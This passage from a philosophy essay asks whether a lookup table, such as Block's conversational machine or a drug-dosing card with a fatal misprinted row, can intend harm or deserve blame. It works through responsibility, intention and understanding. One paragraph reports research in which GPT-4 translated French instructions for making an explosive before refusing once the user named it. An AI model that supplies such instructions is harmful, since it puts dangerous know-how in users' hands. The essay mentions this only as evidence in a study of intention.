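Fischer and Ravizza, whose objection to Strawson came up earlier, ask what kind of process produced an act instead of whether the agent had alternatives. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012), a chapter first published in 1998, they say that people have "guidance control" of an action if it comes from their own reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. It must be receptive to reasons, meaning that it registers them in a fairly regular pattern, and reactive to them, meaning that it can produce a different action when there is good reason for one.

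We can test whether the nephew's deliberation responds to reasons by keeping the process the same and varying the circumstances. If he had learned that the police were watching the kitchen, he would have left the drug in his pocket, so his deliberation does respond to reasons, even if it could only have led to murder in the actual circumstances. The test is compatible with determinism because it concerns what would have happened if the reasons had been different. By the same test, Jones is responsible, as Frankfurt held, because Black's plan played no part in the process that led to Jones's act.

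Fischer and Ravizza's account is about people, so applying it to a card extends it. If the man had not had kidney disease, the card would have listed 8 milligrams instead of 40. The card therefore responds to kidney disease in a sense, but in the wrong direction, since kidney disease is a reason for a smaller dose. In the other three pairs of rows that differ only in the kidney column, the dose is 4 milligrams lower for the patient with kidney disease. One bad row doesn't settle whether the card responds to reasons, because a careless nurse also gets some cases wrong.

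The more serious problem for the card is that so few reasons affect its output. If a doctor shouted that 40 milligrams would kill the patient, the card would still read 40. Block's machine could answer the doctor sensibly, so it easily passes the test if responding to reasons just means giving different outputs when the reasons differ.

Retrieving answers doesn't seem enough to excuse the table, because people do it too. A nurse might memorise all eight doses and give 40 without thinking, and we could still blame her, because she can notice that 40 is four times the next highest dose, wonder why, and look it up. Her memory is part of a larger process that can recognise a reason and correct the answer. The card can't do this, because it has only the results of the pharmacist's reasoning, including the mistake.

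In his doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) takes the opposite view of a similar device. His "Moral Decision Machine" has a vast database of snapshots of people's moral decisions. It examines its situation with sensors, finds a snapshot that matches in every relevant way and does what the person in it did. Gudmunsen argues that this machine responds adequately to moral reasons, even though it might be unable to identify or understand them. He answers the objection that it doesn't use its own judgement by comparing it to a person using a calculator, whose actions are still her own.

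The comparison isn't very convincing, because the person with the calculator has her own reason for wanting the sum. Gudmunsen's own example also raises a problem. He imagines the machine negotiating with a hostage-taker. It first copies the tactics of a very cautious negotiator. When they fail, it finds a new snapshot and copies an aggressive negotiator who wants to storm the building. Gudmunsen grants that this is erratic but thinks it is still competent. Each move may well be competent, but it is hard to say whose reasons the machine is acting on, since the cautious negotiator's reasons have no connection with the aggressive one's.

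Gudmunsen still agrees that the machine is not responsible. It defers to the people in its database, acting as though whatever they did must be right. If that kind of deference undermines autonomy, as some philosophers think, the machine is not autonomous and can't be to blame.

His conclusion resembles Fischer and Ravizza's other requirement, that the mechanism be the agent's own. On their account, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. A child does this, roughly, by coming to see that her choices have effects and that other people may fairly react to her because of them. The dispensing card has no view of itself, so it can't take responsibility. Block's machine could type that it takes full responsibility, but that would be another stored reply, like its apology to the widow.

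### Plum and his programmers

Somebody else fixed everything the table would ever do, which may seem a better excuse than determinism. The philosopher Derk Pereboom sees no important difference between the two. He gives four versions of a story about a man called Plum, who deliberates, kills White for selfish reasons, and meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility.

1. Neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain directly when he makes the decision.
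2. They programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, so that he would eventually decide to kill White.
3. Strict training at home and in his community had the same effect.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first version. He then argues that no step from one version to the next makes a relevant difference. For example, in a passage Gudmunsen quotes, Pereboom says it seems irrelevant whether the programming happened a few seconds or forty years before the murder. If he is right, Plum isn't responsible in the fourth version either, and neither is anyone else if determinism is true.

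The table is more extreme than any of these. Plum's programmers gave him a way of reasoning, and he still had to work out what to do about White. The pharmacist wrote down the dose itself, and Block's team wrote down every reply. Adding the table to the front of Pereboom's series wouldn't strengthen his argument, even though other people settled its conduct more completely than Plum's. Unlike Plum, the table doesn't deliberate, so our certainty that it is innocent may rest on a reason that doesn't apply to him.

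Some compatibilists reply that Plum is responsible even if someone manipulated him. Frankfurt held that a person's responsibility depends on what he is like, however he came to be that way. Gary Watson argued that if another agent's control over what we do takes away our freedom, determination by nature must do so too. This reply is consistent, but many people find it hard to accept. Alfred Mele imagines a philosopher, Beth, whose dean gets scientists to replace her values with those of her hard-working colleague Ann. Beth now thinks as Ann does and is happy with her new life, but the scientists still seem to have violated her autonomy.

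Compatibilists who share this reaction say an agent's history matters. Fischer thinks Plum is not responsible when neuroscientists control him directly, because the mechanism isn't his own. But if they designed him at the start of his life, he can be responsible, because there was no earlier Plum whose values they overrode. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom concedes he neglected this ownership condition.

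Under Fischer's distinction, the card's history resembles that of the Plum he is willing to blame, because the pharmacist didn't override anything when she made it. If the card fails the ownership condition, it must be because it can't take responsibility for anything, not because someone else wrote its answers.

The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä take a stricter view, arguing that robots can't be responsible, whatever their abilities, because other agents engineered their characters. Gudmunsen thinks this goes too far. On his account, an agent lacks autonomy over an act if another agent's action is the act's "causal source", roughly the cause that most reliably makes the difference to whether the act happens. A designer might avoid this by letting evolutionary processes shape the machine. The dispensing card fails Gudmunsen's condition for autonomy because the 40 came from the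 pharmacist's slip.

But Block's machine could have come together by accident, and so could the card. Suppose some spilt ink dried into the same eight rows. No agent's action determined these doses, so the new card meets Gudmunsen's condition, but it is no more to blame than the old one. The old card's innocence therefore can't depend on its having had an author, just as the random box's innocence can't depend on determinism. A nephew who came into existence by a similar accident, already greedy and planning to get the house, would be a much harder case. Frankfurt would presumably blame him, because he wanted the old man dead and acted on that wish.

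## Whether a table can intend harm

The nephew who came into existence by accident is a harder case than the spilt ink because he wants something and acts to get it. If a table could do the same, we might reasonably blame it, regardless of who wrote its rows. But people use the word "intention" in several ways. Cano Córdoba's *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a doctoral thesis from Graz University of Technology, summarises three that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished. A person can intend to do something in future, can do one thing with the intention of achieving another, and can do something intentionally rather than by accident. The nephew may have intended for weeks to kill his uncle. He stirs the tea with the intention of killing him, and he kills him intentionally.

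### Intending, foreseeing and having a function

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test for the intention with which someone acts. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if some other act would have suited her just as well, had that act been certain to bring the outcome about too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the money were coming anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were doomed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he merely foresees its destruction. In the same way, the nephew who poisons the whole pot intends his uncle's death but only foresees the housekeeper's. (Some lawyers would say that he "indirectly" intends hers, because it is an almost certain side-effect.)

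Intending an outcome is also different from having it as a function. A smoke alarm's function is to wake people, but it would sound just the same if everyone were already awake. The dispensing card's function is to give safe doses, because the pharmacist made it for that, and the fatal row is a failure of that function. If the nephew had made a card for killing people, its function would be to kill, but the card still wouldn't intend anyone's death.

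Philosophers also use "intentionality" much more broadly, to mean the property of being about something. The nephew's belief that his uncle is rich is about his uncle, though he doesn't intend anything by having it. The 40 on the card is about milligrams of a drug, at least for the staff who read it that way. But an object can be about something without having any intentions, as a shopping list can be about milk.

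### Plans with nothing left to plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman explains intentions by their role in a person's thinking. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises his theory, desires describe states that someone might prefer, while intentions commit her to a course of action. Once she has formed an intention, she rules out options that conflict with it, so she doesn't reconsider everything she might do at every moment. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that she has to find a way to carry out the intention, and that she keeps track of whether her attempts are working.

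Once the nephew has decided to poison the tea on Sunday, he has to find the drug and a moment when the kitchen is empty. He turns down an invitation to go fishing that day. If his uncle leaves the first cup untouched, he pours another.

Nothing on the dispensing card could play this part. The card does no later reasoning that a plan could guide, and it doesn't register whether the patient lived. Block's machine seems a better candidate. Suppose it announces early in the hour that it will talk the judge out of buying a motorcycle, then steers every topic back to road accidents. The announcement restricts what it types later, because it can only use stored strings that begin with the conversation so far, and the team left out the strings in which Aunt Bertha forgets her purpose.

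Still, the machine never has to work out how to carry out its purpose, because the team did that when they wrote the strings. In the version that picks at random, the machine makes a fresh draw at each turn from the strings that still fit, so it doesn't keep to the string it drew before. Its replies are consistent because every string left in the draw is consistent. If intentions are plans that guide further planning, the machine doesn't have any, although a transcript of the conversation would suggest that it does.

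Bratman's account may apply only to creatures with limited time and memory, since a being with every answer ready would arguably have no need to plan. Such a being might still want things, but we would need some reason to think that the table does.

### The fatal row and the grades of guilt

The grades of *mens rea* give the same result for the dispensing card. Purpose, knowledge and recklessness all require a mind that is aiming at the death or aware of the risk, and the card contains no information about death or risk. Adding a column with the chance of death for each dose would not make the card reckless, just as a health warning does not make a cigarette packet reckless.

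Negligence might seem to fit the card better, because it doesn't require any particular state of mind. Dennett quotes a dictionary definition of *mens rea* that lists "the nonmental state of negligence" beside purpose and belief. The card falls short of some standard, since a good dispensing card would show 4.

The card falls short of a standard, but so does a faulty thermometer, and we call that defective, not negligent. A standard of care specifies what someone should notice and what they should do about it, and the card could not have done anything more carefully. So although negligence is not a state of mind, only something with a mind seems able to be negligent. The pharmacist is a much better candidate for negligence, since she wrote 40 instead of 4 and apparently never compared the card with her notes.

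Block's machine could type that 40 milligrams might well kill the patient and then recommend 40 milligrams anyway. If its sentences express beliefs, this looks like recklessness. Whether they do depends on what it takes to have a belief, and Daniel Dennett's account attributes beliefs to machines more readily than most.

### Deep Blue's purposes

Dennett's *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020, first published in the 1990s) calls something an intentional system if we can predict and explain its behaviour by crediting it with beliefs, desires and enough rationality to act on them. He calls treating it this way the intentional stance. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a dog. If the dog wants food and believes that nobody is watching the table, we can guess that it will take the food.

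Dennett's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. While Kasparov was ferociously attacking its king, Deep Blue took a stray pawn. It had calculated, as no human had, that it had time to do so. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, would never have dared to play the move. Dennett concludes that Deep Blue, rather than its designers, beat Kasparov, just as Kasparov's teachers did not win his games for him. He thinks that Deep Blue had beliefs about the position and purposes on the board.

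Dennett also points out that *mens rea* doesn't require emotion. A cold-blooded murderer is no less guilty for feeling nothing, and Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could meet the requirement with purposes and beliefs alone. But Dennett says Deep Blue's "skeletal" beliefs and desires are "not quite" enough for legal culpability. Deep Blue can't cheat, so it has no opportunity to do anything blameworthy. Moral responsibility also requires what he calls higher-order intentionality, such as beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires, a requirement he later applies to HAL.

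The stance doesn't help us predict what the dispensing card will do. If we suppose that the card wants patients to recover and knows what kidney disease does, we predict seven rows correctly but get the fatal one wrong. If we suppose instead that it wants patients dead, we get only the fatal row right. Reading the card is easier and gives the right answer for every row.

The stance works very well on Block's machine, since the only practical way to predict what it will type is to think of it as Aunt Bertha. So the machine seems to have beliefs and purposes under Dennett's definition, although it plans nothing and, if Block is right, has the intelligence of a toaster.

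Dennett could accept this and say that the machine has purposes of the thin kind that Deep Blue has, and that people who find this absurd expect too much of the word "purpose". This would be consistent, but he couldn't then use higher-order intentionality to deny that the machine is a responsible agent. He says that one of Deep Blue's shortcomings is that it can't converse about the themes in its own play. Block's machine, however, can talk for the whole hour about its opinions and its doubts about them, so anyone taking the intentional stance would credit it with beliefs about its own beliefs on the same grounds as before.

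He might instead use Block's distinction between a machine that works out its own answers, as Deep Blue did, and one that repeats answers other people worked out. By that test, the purposes we detect in the replies of Block's machine are the team's. Similarly, we can predict what Aunt Bertha's letters will say from her beliefs and desires, but nobody thinks the letters themselves have beliefs or desires.

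This reply is attractive, but it seems to conflict with another passage in the essay. Dennett says that, in principle, people could write by hand all the information that makes up a HAL, including false memories of a past it never had, and that the result would deserve the same moral standing as a being with a real past. So being written by hand can't disqualify the table. He could say that a hand-written HAL, unlike the table, would still have to work out what to do once someone switched it on. I think that is his best answer, but it makes having a purpose depend on what happens inside the machine, as Block said intelligence does.

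Intent is also hard to establish from behaviour. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out, we can usually guess what an animal wants, so we can infer what it believes from how it behaves. If we know neither its beliefs nor its goals, many combinations of the two will fit its behaviour. The best evidence that somebody is lying is often that he acts against what he says, but Block's original machine only talks. A kind Aunt Bertha and a malicious one who pretends to be kind for the full hour could have exactly the same table.

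### Blame as a number

Another approach is to define intention and blame mathematically, then ask what a table would need to intend harm or deserve blame. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts with an agent who can choose among several acts. The agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be, including how acts lead to outcomes. The agent also has a utility function, which gives each complete outcome a number according to how much the agent prefers it.

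The degree of blameworthiness of an act *a* for a harm, compared with another act *b*, is

δ × (N − max(c(b) − c(a), 0)) / N

δ is how much more likely the harm is under *a* than under *b*, or zero if *a* doesn't make it more likely. The terms c(a) and c(b) are the expected costs of the acts, such as effort or danger, measured in utility. N is a number larger than any of these costs, and the larger it is, the less an act's cost counts as a mitigating factor. The overall degree is the highest value across the available alternatives.

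Suppose the pharmacist sends her card to the ward without checking it, which takes no effort and carries a 0.02 chance of a fatal error. Checking it would take 1 unit of effort and cut the chance to 0.001. Scrapping the card and working out every patient's dose herself would take 9 units and cut the chance to 0.0005. We set N at 10.

| Alternative | Chance of fatal error | Extra cost | δ | Cost factor | Degree of blameworthiness |
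|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the card | 0.001 | 1 | 0.019 | 0.9 | 0.0171 |
| Work out every dose herself | 0.0005 | 9 | 0.0195 | 0.1 | 0.00195 |

Her degree of blameworthiness is therefore 0.0171, mostly because she could easily have avoided nearly all the risk. With N at 100, it would be about 0.0188. If she had checked the card, the only safer alternative would have been to work out every dose herself, and her blameworthiness would have been 0.0001. If the nephew's poison had a 0.95 chance of killing his uncle and he could have left the tea alone without giving anything up, his would be 0.95.

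The pharmacist's figure is the same whether or not anybody dies, because it depends only on the risks before she acted. If she was sure that her copying was perfect, by her own probabilities a check would have made no difference, and δ would be zero. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow us to use the probabilities she should have had instead. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings. This is a sensible way to handle negligence, but somebody still has to decide what the pharmacist should have believed.

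The definition of intention closely resembles the test with Bob's garage. A person intends to affect something by her act if some alternative would become at least as good for her once that thing was fixed as her act would leave it. Suppose the pharmacist skipped the check to save an afternoon, because she thought the check would hardly change the risk. She would have checked if the afternoon were free either way, so she intended to save it. But she would still have skipped the check if the patients' fate were the same either way, so she didn't intend to affect whether they lived. To intend a particular outcome, a person must also think it possible and like it at least as much as the other results she considers possible. The nephew meets this condition, since his uncle's death is the result he likes best.

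Under these definitions, oddly, someone can intentionally cause a harm without being blameworthy for it. If Black is certain to get Smith killed whatever Jones does, Jones's degree of blameworthiness for Smith's death is zero even if Jones deliberately poisons him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, because in real life nobody could be quite certain about Black, but Frankfurt would surely disagree. They also say that their "blameworthiness" may be nearer to what others call responsibility. By their definition, someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto one person to save five is fully blameworthy for that one death, though most people wouldn't say he deserves blame.

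We can't apply any of this to the card, because it has no probabilities or utility function. It doesn't rank a live patient above a dead one or the reverse. Inventing a utility function for it wouldn't show intent, since we can write one for any table that gives the highest value to whatever the table does. The fatal row would then count as a deliberate choice, and so would every correct row.

People don't have complete probabilities and utilities either, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit. The pharmacist has never assigned a number to an afternoon or to a stranger's life. But she has some beliefs about mistakes and some preferences about patients that affect what she does, and the formula is a simplified description of them.

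### Testing for intention from outside

Since it is hard to look inside a modern AI system for beliefs and preferences, some researchers have tried to detect intention from behaviour. In a second version of their test, Ward and colleagues make an outcome certain and watch whether the system changes its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. If it does, they say it "behaviourally" intended the outcome. They prove that this test agrees with a definition based on the system's own beliefs and utilities, provided that the system always adopts the best policy after any change to its environment and switches only when the new policy is strictly better.

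Researchers have applied the test to agents that others had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin at the end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of one agent, it still carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end once the coin was in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin.

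Ward and colleagues also tried GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, this is evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. In another example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test has the odd implication that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have changed its priorities.

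The dispensing card fails the test for every outcome. Even if the man were certain to die of something else that night, or to survive any dose, the card would still read 40. But Block's machine could pass the aspirin test easily, because the team would have written one reply for a user who is waiting for an ambulance and another for a user who isn't.

Strictly, only the input has changed. The machine's policy hasn't, since a policy covers every possible input and the rows are the same. But the ambulance in the GPT-4 test was also just a change of input, and Ward and colleagues counted a reply with a different meaning as a change of policy. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far terms like "policy" apply to language models, and that a very broad range of systems may count as having intentions under their test. If we apply the test to Block's machine as they applied it to GPT-4, the machine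 counts as having intentions.

Starting from a given situation, Cano Córdoba calculates the highest and lowest chances of an outcome that any policy could achieve. The gap between them is the system's "agency", or how much difference it could make. The "intention quotient" is where the system's actual policy falls in this gap, from 0 for the policy that best avoids the outcome to 1 for the policy that best achieves it.

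He tried this on a simulated car that had hit a pedestrian near a puddle and a parked truck. The car had too little agency for a verdict in the original accident, so he varied the conditions, such as by removing the truck or making the road less slippery. When the car had enough agency, he counted a score of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. Of the three drivers he compared, the one he had programmed to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance scored 0.86, one that ignored pedestrians scored 0.53, and a cautious one scored 0.14.

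Every driver in this study is formally a lookup table, because the study models an agent as a fixed rule that gives one action for each state. So being a table doesn't rule out intention under this method, and we can apply the method directly to the dispensing card. Suppose that 40 milligrams kills any patient with probability 0.9 and that the right dose, the safest available, does so with probability 0.01. The card's agency is then 0.89 in every row. Its intention quotient for killing the patient is 1 in the fatal row and 0 in the other seven, which averages to 0.125, so by this method the card didn't intend to kill anyone.

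That answer is right, but partly by luck. If the investigators varied only the ward and the time of day, every case would use the fatal row, and the card would score 1. A card with 40 in all eight rows would score 1 no matter how they varied the patient, even if spilt ink had formed the numbers.

Cano Córdoba doesn't model what a system believes, so he claims to find only "evidence" of intention. He considers a car that misreads 30 on speed signs as 80. By his method, the car may count as speeding intentionally, although it is trying to obey the signs. He defends this result on the grounds that other road users face the same danger either way. That is a good defence for someone deciding whether to take the car off the road, but it doesn't settle blame. A nephew who wants his patients dead is a murderer and a nurse who misreads every 4 as 40 is not, even though both may give exactly the same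 doses.

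## Whether blame requires understanding

The nephew and the nurse who misreads every 4 as 40 also differ in what they understand. He knows that 40 milligrams will kill the patient, and she thinks she is giving a safe dose. Many people would clear a lookup table of blame for a similar reason:

1. To be culpable for a harm, one must understand what one is doing and why it is wrong.
2. A lookup table understands nothing.
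3. So a lookup table is not culpable.

This argument could succeed even if the table had purposes of the thin kind that Dennett found in Deep Blue.

"Understanding" can mean at least three things here. Suppose a note on a hospital ward says "Give 40 mg". A visitor who reads no English doesn't understand the words. A trainee may understand the words but not the consequences, because she doesn't know that 40 mg of the drug is fatal. A four-year-old may know that the medicine would kill her grandfather, and even that killing is wrong, without grasping why it is worse than drawing on the wall. The child lacks moral understanding, which means grasping why an act is wrong, not just being able to call it wrong.

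The dispensing card has none of these. Block's machine could discuss all of them for an hour, but if Block is right, it understands as little as the card does. (McDermott's argument that a table might have a mind is in effect an attack on the second premise.)

A person can be culpable without knowing a language. A man who had never learned one could still see that pushing someone off a cliff would kill them, and he might well be to blame for doing it. But Block's original machine only exchanges words. If "40 milligrams" means nothing to it, it can't know that it has recommended a fatal dose, let alone that it shouldn't have.

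### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that a machine could use words without understanding them is John Searle's, from 1980. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a stock of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the rulebook tells him which symbols to send back, identifying them only by shape. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, although he may not realise that he is answering questions. A computer also just handles symbols according to rules, so Searle concludes that running a program, however good, is not enough for understanding. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) summarises Searle's point as the claim that computational rules can mimic understanding without producing it.

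Searle's room looks just like Block's machine from the outside, but the man inside can compute. Following his rules, he may write a symbol on scrap paper, compare it with one from an earlier question, cross it out and turn to another page. His reply may not exist anywhere until he has finished, whereas Block's machine stores every reply before the test begins.

We can imagine a small version of the room at the hospital. A clerk who has never heard of the drug receives a slip of paper with marks on it. He puts ten counters in a tray, takes out two, three or four for each mark depending on its shape, and sends out the rest. For the man who died, he would have sent out 4 counters, not 40, because he works out each answer instead of copying the number the pharmacist miswrote. But he doesn't know that the counters stand for milligrams, so he understands the dose no better than the card does.

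Searle's conclusion is much stronger than Block's. Block denies intelligence to one very odd kind of program, while Searle's argument, if it works, applies to every program. The usual reply is that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rulebook and scrap paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand a word. His critics say that this begs the question, since the man may now contain a system that understands Chinese even though he doesn't.

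The reply to Searle is plausible to the extent that a lot goes on in the room, such as keeping track of who said what and drawing conclusions from it. A lookup table only finds the right row. So someone can think that Searle is wrong about programs in general and still accept that a lookup table understands nothing.

### Ignorance, children and psychopaths

The first premise is too strong as it stands, because it would excuse the nurse who misread the chart as well as the nurse with the mislabelled vial.

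Sometimes people are to blame for their ignorance. Suppose the hospital ran a training session on the new drug, and another nurse signed the register and went to lunch instead. A month later, she gave a fatal dose in good faith. We can trace her fault back to the lunch, when she knew she was missing something that mattered. This works less well for the nurse who misread the chart, since she never decided to be careless. Like the man who forgot the bourbon, she failed to use a capacity she had. So the premise should require only that the person understood or could reasonably have been expected to.

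Some people understand what they are doing but not why it is wrong. A doctor might, for example, give foreign patients too little pain relief because he sincerely believes that their pain matters less. Few would accept this belief as an excuse. People would blame him in large part for failing to see that what he does is wrong. The weaker premise can explain this, because he already understands that it is wrong to leave his compatriots in pain and so could have been expected to see that the same is true of foreign patients.

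Weakening the premise doesn't make the card culpable, because nobody could have expected the card to understand anything. For the same reason, saying that ignorance excuses the card is misleading. The nurse with the mislabelled vial has an excuse because she normally knows what she is giving, and this time someone else's mistake prevented her from knowing.

The card is more like a three-year-old who tips her grandfather's pills into his tea because she is playing cafés. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) counts toddlers as agents, because they can act, but not as moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) similarly says that a child may act freely and intentionally without fully knowing what harm is. The three-year-old is therefore exempt rather than excused, and she would still be exempt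 if she had known exactly which pills they were.

Psychopaths are a harder test because they can understand both words and consequences. According to Véliz, they can discuss moral arguments and report what other people think is wrong, but have no moral convictions of their own. She cites Neil Levy's argument that they are not full moral agents, because they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and are not responsible for being the way they are. On this view, a psychopath who poisons his uncle is exempt from blame, although the courts may have good reason to lock him up.

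Semler suggests that psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents who apply moral concepts correctly but choose to ignore them. If they are exempt, she adds, it may be because they govern their own conduct poorly, not because they lack sympathy. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) point out in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* that several prominent philosophers think psychopaths can be blameworthy in the attributability sense, even if sanctioning them would be unfair.

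Block's lookup table can sound like a psychopath, since it says that killing is wrong but presumably feels nothing. But a psychopath who poisons his uncle's tea knows that the tea is deadly and wants to inherit his uncle's house. If he is exempt from blame anyway, the table should be too, because it understands even less. If he is to blame, it is partly because of what he knew and wanted, so his guilt wouldn't show that the table is guilty.

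### Moral understanding and pain

Véliz thinks no machine can have moral understanding unless it can feel. Her argument starts with philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people and behave like them but have no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends as people do, but without feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some of what they do, such as deciding who gets a job. Zombies could do harm, but so can hurricanes, which aren't moral agents, so she asks whether a zombie could be one.

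She argues that it couldn't, roughly as follows.

1. A moral agent must be able to recognise other people's moral claims and act on them.
2. To recognise these claims, it must understand what it is to hurt someone.
3. Only a being that has felt pain can understand that.
4. Zombies and algorithms have never felt anything, so they are not moral agents.

Véliz doesn't require experience of every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because she has some idea of what pain is like. But suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason the woman gave if it has never felt pain. She makes a similar point about a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. The person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, which only has an instruction to help.

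Véliz writes that for a machine that feels nothing, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps with numerical weights. This nearly describes the dispensing card, which clearly fails her condition, and Block's machine presumably fails it too. She admits she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she can't prove it about rocks either, and she thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who says algorithms do feel.

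Véliz also doubts that machines will match human moral judgement, because she thinks nobody can write morality down as a set of rules. A programmer who wants a robot not to cause suffering might tell it not to make people cry. But vaccinations make children cry, so he has to add an exception, and sooner or later the robot will meet a case he didn't think of. This worry is sensible for robots that follow rules, but it doesn't apply to Block's machine. The team needs no general rule about crying, because its members judge every possible conversation separately. If they judge well, the machine will give wise moral advice for the whole hour while only looking up sentences. So reliably giving the right moral answer can't be the same as moral understanding.

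She also fears that if people blame algorithms, the designers and managers who are really responsible will escape blame and become reckless. This practical argument may give us a good reason not to blame a machine, but it doesn't help show whether the machine is culpable. A teacher might likewise have good reasons not to blame a guilty pupil.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about pain. Véliz says that feeling is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, in reply to the objection that psychopaths can feel pain and still don't appreciate morality. She also cites a study that found that callous people tend to tolerate pain better, which suggests to her that psychopaths may be less sentient than others. This is rather weak support, since a correlation among people who all feel some pain is little evidence about a being that feels none. It would help to know exactly what such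 a being would fail to understand.

### Semler's four capacities

Semler imagines philosophers and computer scientists trying to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any ability except consciousness. There would be nothing it is like to be this robot, although it could use information in memory and reasoning. She considers four capacities that moral agency requires and argues that the robot could have them all. The lookup table presumably isn't conscious either, so if she is right, we need to check whether it has these four capacities.

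The robot must first be able to act, which on the standard theory requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler argues that these often involve no feeling. A woman who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but there is nothing it is like to believe this. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling any longing. The card has no beliefs or desires, with or without feelings. Block's machine has them on Dennett's theory, which depends only on patterns of behaviour. It probably lacks them on theories that require beliefs to cause other mental states, because it doesn't have the causal links between thoughts that Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson described.

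It must also have moral concepts. Semler thinks that having a concept is roughly being able to use it accurately in sophisticated ways. On a stricter test she mentions, anyone who can think "dogs are cute" and "cats are scary" should also be able to think "cats are cute" and "dogs are scary". Block's machine can produce all four sentences if the judge leads it to them. But it stores each reply separately, so it doesn't produce the new sentences by recombining anything, and the team could have left one out without affecting the others.

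Semler and Véliz disagree most directly about the concept of pain. Semler accepts that an unconscious robot wouldn't know what pain feels like. But it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough to know one's obligations. People manage with incomplete concepts too. For example, a blind woman with a device that measures the frequency of light could have the concept of red without ever having seen it.

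The next capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons, which Semler divides into three parts. Suppose Aleks can take a short path home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. He has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as a reason against the short path, and be able to change his route because of it. Block's machine will recommend the longer path if the judge describes this situation to it, and the shorter one if he leaves out the bystander. But the team, not the machine, weighed the injury against the time saved.

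Finally, the robot needs moral understanding. Semler points out that someone might follow a moral rulebook and respond correctly to reasons without understanding them, like the man in a moral version of the Chinese room. To say what he lacks, she borrows a list of six abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Applied to the overdose, someone who understands why it was wrong to give the man 40 milligrams can:

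1. follow another person's explanation of why it was wrong;
2. explain in her own words why it was wrong;
3. conclude that it was wrong from the information that it would poison him;
4. draw a similar conclusion about a similar case, such as leaving a patient without insulin;
5. give the right explanation once she knows that the overdose was wrong;
6. give the right explanation in the similar case.

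None of these abilities seems to involve feeling anything. A transcript would suggest that Block's machine has all six, but the way the machine produces its answers casts doubt on at least two of them. The team wrote the explanation it gives. Asking about a similar case tests whether someone can go beyond what others have told her, and the machine never does, because the team has already dealt with every case the judge could describe.

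The table therefore has Semler's four capacities if they consist only in producing the right outputs, but not if they require the right kind of process. Her descriptions mostly suggest a process, since she speaks of weighing reasons and taking something as a reason. She also says that merely using a concept may not be enough to have it, and that simple chatbots are not moral agents. The zombie that she and Véliz disagree about has all the processes of a human brain without the experience, while Block's machine has hardly any of those processes. So even if Semler is right that a zombie could be to blame, it doesn't follow that a table could.

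Semler may be wrong about the zombie. She argues that people can understand what they haven't experienced. For example, people who have never been refugees can see why it matters that someone else is one, and people who can't imagine an octopus's suffering can understand why it is wrong to cause it. But everyone in these examples has suffered in some way. Véliz could reply that they are extending what they know of suffering from their own lives, as the childless woman does when she sympathises with a woman in labour. Semler acknowledges this objection and admits that her claim is somewhat speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She answers that those who insist on consciousness must explain what a little experience of pain adds to the knowledge that pain is bad.

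It is fair to ask what having felt pain adds to an understanding of it. One possible answer is a grasp of how bad pain is and why anyone should care. Blame may not require this much. Suppose a zombie poisoned its uncle for his house, knew that he would die in agony, and could explain why this was wrong. It would be very hard to excuse the zombie on the ground that it had never felt pain itself. But neither side needs to settle this to clear the dispensing card of blame.

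### Morality without a mind

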